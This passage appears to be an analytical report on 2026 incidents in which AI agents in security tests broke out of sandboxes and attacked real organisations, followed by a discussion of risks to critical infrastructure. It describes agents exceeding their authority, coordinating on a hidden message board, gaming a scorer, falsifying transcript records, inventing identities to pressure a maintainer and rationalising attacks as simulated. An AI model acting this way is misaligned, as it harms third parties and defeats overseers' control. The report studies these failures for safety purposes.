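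The agents also shared the results of experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent volunteered to try to trigger a reset of its own sandbox and never returned. Others concluded that the crash was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Coordinators looked for agents that had nearly used up their working budget and pressed them to take such risks. The group could therefore learn from failures that would have ended a lone agent's search.

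The agents' coordination was uneven. They introduced "hold" and "veto" messages to avoid interfering with each other, but one agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan. In another case, an agent that had found email credentials in the application it was using asked whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first dropped the idea.

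Few agents showed such restraint. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part, but most continued. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

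### Why the agents went so far

OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to tasks with no solution. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the test's programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Both the 22% and the 30–40% figures may be right, because agents could have obtained some answers in a way the test's designers did not intend.

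OpenAI had let some agents reason far more than its public products allow, to measure their maximum ability. The models rarely gave up, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board.

Training had also rewarded this kind of probing. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original through a flaw in the set-up, copied it, and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, although the site offered no way to set one. It gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the training runs behind the main model.

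The habit of passing on discoveries probably had a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the models extended this behaviour to channels nobody had provided. In the training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

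The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because within hours of starting the board they had found a way to generate the answer to any task. The agents had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version had no such check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

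The accounts overlap more than this suggests. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in solutions or records of other attempts. They did not check these labels in detail. But if the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

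The agents' concern about the scorer also led them to tamper with records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries for commands or their results in about 7% of the transcripts. These appear to have been small tests aimed at the scorer, not at human reviewers. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

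Unclear instructions do not seem to explain the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues write that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. However, OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

A significant weakness of their investigation is that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in six days. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had deliberately deceived them. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a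 note in the text.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its scale was unusual, and the agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. But agents working on the spreadsheet and protein tasks had already probed Artifactory and written notes there in May, with no cybersecurity test involved. OpenAI also concedes that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, so more agents are likely to meet impossible tasks and look for other routes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to be enough as agents become more capable.

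## What agents do when nothing stops them reaching real systems

OpenAI's agents had to break through barriers to reach Hugging Face. In several other tests in 2026, agents already had open internet access, usually by mistake and in one case on purpose. Whether they entered real organisations' systems depended on whether the model recognised that a target was real and then stopped.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

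Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs turned up three incidents in six runs. All three happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

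That review missed some runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

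Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In four separate runs, it couldn't find the name, came across a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that company instead. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted a user's account, and the attack ended only when the company's system stopped responding.

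Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there, which required an email address. At one point it looked for money to buy a phone number so that it could get an email address. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this objection, partly because the system clock showed a date in 2026.

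The test environment automatically shut down the machine that an internal research model had been told to target. The model searched for the target elsewhere and tested at length whether the internet it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet and broke into an unrelated company's systems. Later it saw the name of a real company, and it was the only one of the four models to declare the system out of scope and end the attack.

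In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command for doing so didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it entered a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information.

Google's Gemini did something similar in May 2026, also in tests by Irregular. It entered the systems of three real organisations, once by guessing a password and twice with credentials it found in public code repositories. Google stated that the model stopped in all three cases, though only after it had got in. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, reconstructed the case from press reports and found no public technical report, so the claim relies on Google's statement. Meta has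 also confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. On this account, the models had been told they were offline and arguably had good reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped.

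By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

The revision deserves some weight because it was unflattering to Anthropic. In July the company mainly blamed a faulty set-up, but in September it blamed models it had trained and, in two cases, already released. This is still a company's analysis of its own product, though. METR, which had already examined the OpenAI incident, agreed to independently investigate these four incidents as well.

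### Rerunning the incidents with altered evidence

Much of the September analysis relies on resampling. Researchers cut off an incident's transcript at a chosen point, change something in it and let the model continue from there many times. If the model attacks just as often after they change a piece of evidence in the transcript, that evidence probably didn't drive the attack.

Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript from just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the registry was real. With the signs, the model wrote that the registry might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of reruns with or without them. When Anthropic added a single line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the planned route, although in 22% of reruns it looked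 for a simulated place to upload it.

Mythos 5 could recognise signs that the systems were real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. The original had clearly labelled about 1% that way. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But the original had still described 72% of the results as part of a simulation.

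The model's own recent activity seems to have strongly affected whether it stopped. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely.

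Opus 4.7 had a different weakness, which was to assume that it was authorised. It already accepted that the company was real, so adding a record showing a business several years old made little difference. It interacted with the company's site in 69% of unmodified reruns and 67% of reruns with the record. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions were reading rather than attacking. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. When researchers pressed the model to name who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

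The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the model had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In the other runs, it might still have stopped later. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the probability of stopping within 200 actions would be 1 − 0.945^20, or about 68%. But if the model tends to repeat its earlier decision to continue, it could have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

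Researchers reran the same model with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, it quit within four turns of its target disappearing.

Anthropic also looked inside the models for signs of unstated doubt about what they wrote. It found a few, but its tools can produce false explanations, so it treats the results as weak evidence.

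### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

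In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent had also sent files to real people, and one recipient suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

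This was a case of misused access, since no agent broke out of its sandbox or tried to. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The message board in OpenAI's package service had developed in much the same way.

AISI's set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no permitted way to solve the challenge. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet either. But agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI could not at first establish when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing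 with real people. It also began checking old evaluations for similar behaviour, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by then.

A later AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined what the agent had understood. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffolding around a long-running agent periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary, a step known as compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer.

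After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Saying this did not stop it from attacking in every sample with all 16 additions in place. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition had also worked most of the time in Anthropic's reruns.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. However, the size of the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear mismatch in just three models, all of them Claude models.

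The researchers argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", since its mistakes all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured that conclusion. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

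### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

A handful of incidents can't show how a model usually behaves, so both organisations built simulated versions and ran them many times. Anthropic used capture-the-flag tasks that had no solution within the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 different scenarios and counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Both tested these four Claude models:

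| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 behaved far worse than the other models in both columns. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, look moderately dangerous in one column and almost safe in the other. The measures differ, since Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity, but the same model scoring 31% in one column and 1% in the other suggests that the design of the simulation also matters a great deal. Neither column is a usable estimate of how often these models would attack real systems.

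In Anthropic's simulation, an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. The company also doesn't know how often an agent in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear permissions. A more serious problem is that researchers can't easily tell from a simulation whether the model would have stopped if its target had been real. In every one of Anthropic's harmful runs, the model had said that either the whole environment or the people in it were fake. This was true, whereas in the real incidents the same claim was a mistake and perhaps an excuse.

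Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model may behave better than usual when it suspects its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of AISI's runs. Newer Claude models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether those models had become safer or better at spotting such tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it had stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

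Models gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack was out of scope or harmful, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but if such obstacles were the reason, a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attempted it.

### Agents that lose track of their limits

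Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when the text it was working from prohibited doing so. A more ordinary danger is that the prohibition drops out of that text. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with office and engineering tasks in which nobody tried to trick the agent and it always had a permitted way to finish. In one task, the agent had to prepare to reverse a faulty software release and then wait for the release owner's approval.

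The experiment independently varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether a compacted summary had dropped the agent's limits, and whether the environment made an out-of-bounds action possible. Each of five models ran all eight combinations five times in each of six kinds of task, for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed something in the simulated environment. Considering such an action, or attempting one that the system blocked, didn't count.

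| | Out-of-bounds action impossible | Out-of-bounds action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could still see its limits | 0% | 9.33% |
| Summary had dropped the limits | 0% | 55% |

Ying and colleagues describe this as a strong interaction between missing limits and opportunity, which they calculate as (55 − 0) − (9.33 − 0), or about 46 percentage points. But the zeros are guaranteed, because an agent can't take an action that the environment doesn't offer. The informative comparison is within the right-hand column, where removing the limits raised the rate about sixfold. Pressure had a smaller effect. It raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the limits were missing and the action was possible, and one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

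The researchers then tried ten new kinds of task, such as issuing refunds and suspending accounts. Each task put the agent under pressure, omitted the limits on its authority and made an out-of-bounds action available. Agents exceeded their authority in 62% of 250 runs. With the limits restored and everything else unchanged, they did so in none of 250 runs. A further test on four of the ten tasks showed that the problem was the missing limits, not summarising itself. Agents stayed within bounds in every run when the summary kept the limits, and exceeded them in 87% of runs when it left them out.

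These results are clear-cut partly because of how the researchers set up the test. They removed the limits on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often real summaries lose them. They also chose the four tasks behind the 87% figure because these had produced many violations. In the first experiment, agents broke limits they could see in 28 of 300 runs, so the perfect record in the later tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

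It is also debatable whether an agent that never saw a rule has lost control or was just badly informed. An agent that changes a live system without asking shows poor judgment, since a careful employee with no instructions about approvals might still ask first. But the scaffolding removed the rule, and its builders could have prevented that.

### Operational error and misaligned behaviour

In its July explanation, Anthropic was right that the set-up mattered. A working barrier would have kept the agents away from real systems, whatever they were inclined to do. The operators had also left out instructions that would probably have changed the outcome. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone once it was given a note with that instruction, the research model quit when it had permission, and the early Opus 4.6 was already trying to quit. For those three models, the operational explanation accounts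 for much of what happened.

It explains much less about Mythos 5. Anthropic had told that model it was offline, which might excuse some confusion, but AISI had deliberately given it an open connection and it still attacked strangers. Other models behaved differently when Anthropic gave them the Mythos 5 transcript at the point where it committed to its plan. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of reruns. The test covered only a single turn, and Opus 5 was continuing another model's work, but the environment was identical, so the difference must lie in the models.

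The two readings are therefore compatible. An open connection lets an agent reach outsiders, and the model's inclinations determine whether it attacks them. Either a closed connection or a more careful model could have prevented most of these incidents, so evidence for one cause isn't evidence against the other. AISI (2026) investigated its models' alignment but also insisted that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

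Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked. It released a version trained without them, because staff found that version more usable and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it has not found a single root cause. It also suspects that models trained largely in simulations learn to assume, when uncertain, that they are in one.

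Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for attacks on strangers, but less so for exceeding limits in general. In a separate simulation, Anthropic gave its models ordinary software and data tasks that they could finish only by crossing their sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The agents in *The Missing Boundary* were also doing everyday work, and they exceeded their authority even though they had a permitted way to finish.

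## What changes when the connected system is critical infrastructure

When an agent's output can move machinery in a power grid or a water plant, a failure can harm people who have never used the agent. No agent is publicly known to have caused physical damage this way on its own, so the best evidence of how severe the damage could be comes from tests and accidents that did not involve AI.

### Where AI sits in an industrial network

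CISA's December 2025 guidance lists AI uses at each numbered level of an industrial network, following a common framework called the Purdue model. The right-hand column of this table adds who or what would normally act on the result.

| Level | What is there | AI uses in the guidance | What acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Supplying data to train models | Nothing directly |
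| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state | The controller itself |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and software for overseeing one process or production line | Detecting early signs of faulty equipment | An operator who receives an alert |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Monitoring for the whole site, and archives of process data | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions | Operators and maintenance staff |
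| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company computing | Agents and language models that improve workflows, and joint analysis of business and industrial data | Office staff, or the agent's own tools |

At levels 2 and 3 the AI advises people, while at level 1 it can act on the process directly. CISA calls these uses "established and potential", so the list doesn't show how many plants have adopted any of them. CISA also places autonomous defence of both office and industrial systems at the business levels, which are furthest from the pumps. A security agent there could still block the traffic that controls the pumps.

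Operators can acquire AI just by replacing a device. According to CISA, some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in, and that AI may need an internet connection. For example, vendors have added models that predict how a grid's frequency will behave, and CISA expects later devices to include AI that can modify how a process is controlled. It warns that if vendors are not open about such features, a plant may not know that a device makes outside connections.

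In 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa reported that an AI system trained by trial and error had directly controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. That system was a specialised controller and, unlike an agent built on a language model, could not search a network or take on a new task. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, partly because they can generate plausible but false readings.

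Keeping AI in an advisory role helps only if the people receiving the advice can tell when it is wrong. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually and may miss a safety problem that the AI has missed. False alarms also distract them. Even before language models, software could do harm without giving a bad command. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009), the record of an October 2007 hearing, Representative Michael McCaul recalled that the 2003 blackout on the US East Coast began when a power line touched a tree, and that a software bug made an ordinary outage much worse by disabling an alarm system.

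The guidance underrates this danger in its fictional assessment of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the assessment lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. The system could also report a failing generator as healthy, which could do far more damage.

### Two routes to a physical effect

An agent with control authority can cause harm by making a bad decision. Suppose a water company lets an agent schedule its pumps to run when electricity is cheap. One night the storage tank's level sensor is stuck at 90%, although the tank holds only three hours' supply. The agent relies on that reading and leaves the pumps off to wait for a lower price. The controller carries out the agent's command, and the town runs out of water by morning.

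The agent used only the pumps it was meant to use, so strictly speaking containment did not fail here, and better network barriers would have made no difference. If the agent had only recommended leaving the pumps off, an operator could have checked another gauge first, or noticed that a tank in use never stays at exactly 90%. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

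The other route starts on the business network, where an agent has no authority over machinery. Planning and billing staff need production data, so some link usually joins the offices to the plant. An agent that follows the link might reach the archive of process data, then the supervisory software, and finally a controller. It would normally have to cross several boundaries to get that far. OpenAI's agents crossed a similar series at Hugging Face, often using credentials they had found one step earlier. The US water controllers connected directly to cellular modems had none of these boundaries.

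Zachary Tudor directs security research at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that studies attacks on control systems. He told a House subcommittee that attacks on the specialised computers that run infrastructure are difficult and usually take months or years to prepare (*Testimony of Mr. Zachary Tudor*, 2025). But he also said that many of the best-known attacks of the past decade began in business networks and spread to industrial ones through the links between them.

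An intruder may not need to reach the control systems, because, as Tudor points out, attackers can degrade infrastructure by hitting the business networks that support it. In 2021, the US company Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution after ransomware infected its business computers. An agent could force a utility to do the same by corrupting a business system it relies on, without sending a command to any machine.

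### How commands can damage a machine

The Aurora generator test is the standard demonstration that software can break heavy equipment. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory ran it for the US Department of Homeland Security in March 2007. A generator has to turn in step with the grid it feeds. According to EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, a circuit breaker in the test repeatedly reconnected the generator to the grid while the two were out of step. The mechanical stress damaged the generator. Waltman's *Aurora*, which draws on documents the department released, reports that the generator weighed 27 tons and the test took three minutes.

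Accounts differ on how badly the test damaged the generator. At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, subcommittee chairman James Langevin cited a CNN report that the researchers had destroyed it, and Waltman writes that it blew up. EPRI says only that the test damaged it. Either way, a company has to repair or replace a broken generator, whereas it can restore a deleted database from a copy. Officials told Langevin that the same method could work against larger generators and other rotating machines.

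Waltman explains that the vulnerability lay in digital protective relays, which operate the circuit breakers and are supposed to keep machines from falling out of step. Someone who controls such a relay can use it to damage the equipment it is meant to protect. Separate protective systems can reduce this danger, provided the same intruder can't also reach them.

Aurora is weaker evidence about AI agents. Specialists who knew the machine and intended to damage it spent almost a year planning the test. An agent that got into a substation's network by accident would have none of that preparation, and most of the wrong commands it could send would probably do less damage. The test is also nearly twenty years old. By October 2007 the government had worked out countermeasures, although Langevin had reason to believe that electricity companies had not fully adopted them.

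### A grid that collapsed in 27 seconds

Staff at the invented water company had three hours to notice the mistake. Grid operators in Spain and Portugal had less than half a minute on 28 April 2025, when both countries lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage grid, calls the blackout the most severe incident of its kind in Europe in over 20 years.

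Voltage in Spain was rising that day, and generators disconnect automatically when the voltage at their connection is too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes three large losses of generation: 355 megawatts at 12:32:57, 727 at 12:33:16 and 928 at 12:33:17, a total of about 2,010 megawatts within 20 seconds. Many of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused more generators to disconnect. According to ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025), the whole Iberian system had collapsed by 12:33:24, which was 27 seconds after the first loss.

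Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that does no useful work but strongly affects voltage. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

Both countries also had systems that automatically cut off some customers when a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency. These systems activated as designed, but ENTSO-E found that they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. An automatic safeguard therefore has to be both fast and suited to the failure that is happening.

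In the half hour before the collapse, operators in Spain and France brought under control two periods of unstable power flow, each lasting a few minutes. Their measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. A human overseer can manage a problem that develops over minutes, but once the generators began to disconnect, nobody could have read an alert, understood it and acted in time.

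Recovery took far longer than the collapse, about 2,000 times as long in Spain. Portugal's operator finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's finished at about 04:00, roughly 15 and a half hours after it.

The blackout had no known connection to AI. The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* quotes the chair of ENTSO-E's board, who said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack. The expert panel also blamed a combination of weaknesses rather than a single fault, so the blackout does not show that an agent could black out a country by switching off 355 megawatts, a loss most grids survive.

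The panel found that some generators could change their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. An agent that sells electricity from many solar plants might order such changes whenever the price moved. The orders would come from a business office and fall within the agent's normal authority, so there would be no reason for a security system to block them. This possible danger is inferred from the panel's findings, and nobody has reported such a case.

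### Harm that spreads without a network link

The Iberian grid collapse stranded people on trains that were in working order. Tudor testified that energy, telecommunications, transport and water are deeply interdependent, so a disruption in one often spreads to the others. A firewall between a power company and a waterworks does not protect the waterworks from a power cut. An agent that can affect the grid can therefore stop pumps it has no network connection to, and a diagram of network connections will understate its reach.

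The idea for the Aurora test came from this kind of dependence. McGurk, testifying for the Department of Homeland Security, traced the test to a 2006 analysis that started from the premise of using the electric grid to attack a nuclear facility through its power supply.

Dependence also slows recovery. Most power stations need outside electricity to start up, so operators must begin with the few that can start alone. Portugal had two, and both needed more than one attempt. According to ENTSO-E, one started successfully at 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the blackout began, and the other at 17:26. An agent that caused a grid failure might therefore do lasting harm even if operators cut its access within seconds.

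### One fault at many sites

If many grids or plants use the same supplier, one mistake can reach all of them at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

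CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That prevented further crashes but did not repair the computers that had already failed. Staff had to fix many of them by hand, so recovery took days. On 25 July the company reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online.

Suppose that 100 water companies each use an agent, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month. On average, one company fails per month, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more companies fail in the same month is less than one in a million. If all the failures come from a shared fault, there is a 1% chance each month that all 100 fail together, and then no neighbouring company would have spare crews or equipment to lend. These numbers are invented, and real systems would fall somewhere between the two extremes.

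The market for industrial control systems was already concentrated before AI. An official told the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that a forum with members from 27 companies covered 90% of it. That year, the vendors had used the forum to deal with a change as minor as new dates for daylight saving time, which affected control systems in more than 19 countries. Tudor adds that such systems often stay in use for 30 to 40 years, so a shared weakness can remain long after the supplier knows about it. The market figure is old, but the most capable AI models come from an even smaller group of companies.

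A shared AI model would probably fail less uniformly than systems did in the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's update contained the same error for everyone, whereas agents at different plants read different data and do different tasks. CISA also notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different answers. A closer parallel would be a faulty update to the software around the model, or one misleading document that every agent reads, because either could cause the same problem at many plants at once.

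### An attack on a Mexican water utility

In the best documented use of AI against a control system, people directed the attack. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The victims included the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, analyses this part of the campaign using more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

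The attacker got into the utility's business network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that passed data between the offices and the industrial systems and also let users monitor and control equipment through a web page. Nobody had told Claude to look for such a server, and the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. Claude recognised what the server was for, judged it a valuable target and identified its login page, protected by a single password, as a way in. It then tried a large number of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever entered the control network.

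This was the route from the business network towards the machinery, and the attack stopped at the last boundary Dragos could observe. Dragos doesn't say what the attacker could have done after a successful login, so we can't tell from this case how close the city came to losing water. The case does show that an attacker's ignorance of industrial equipment now protects a utility less than it used to. Dragos found that Claude identified the relevant server within hours, considerably faster than a typical manual operation.

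Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work, according to Gambit Security, which discovered the campaign, but that the attackers broke into several of the victims manually. Dragos found no new techniques. The AI mostly sped up known methods, for instance by cutting the time needed to build attack tools from days or weeks to hours. Dragos sells industrial network monitoring, so its advice to buy more monitoring is unsurprising. Its conclusion that these models offer no new abilities specific to industrial systems is more persuasive, because a more alarming one would have suited its business better.

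The case also matters for agents that no attacker controls. A utility's own office agent could have the same general knowledge and come across the same server while looking for, say, a missing flow reading. Whether it then tried to log in would depend on its instructions and its tendencies, which vary widely between models.

### Whether an agent has caused physical damage on its own

Ordinary hacking is known to cause physical effects. Tudor's examples include two attacks on water systems. In 2023, Iranian state hackers shut down a pump at a water authority near Pittsburgh, although customers kept their water. In 2024, a group linked to Russia made a tank overflow at a Texas water facility. He doesn't attribute either attack to AI.

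No public report describes an AI agent that physically damaged infrastructure without a person directing it to attack. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 reached servers, accounts and software repositories. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, which is a data service rather than equipment. Dragos says it does not currently see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

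That statement covers attackers, but accidents inside a utility would be harder to spot. If an operator follows bad advice from an AI system and damages a pump, the incident report may record only the operator's mistake. CISA recommends that operators log an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Without such logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether an agent sent a harmful command. Language models have also worked mainly at the business levels, so their clean record is weak evidence of how they would behave with direct control of machinery.

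## What makes a containment failure irreversible

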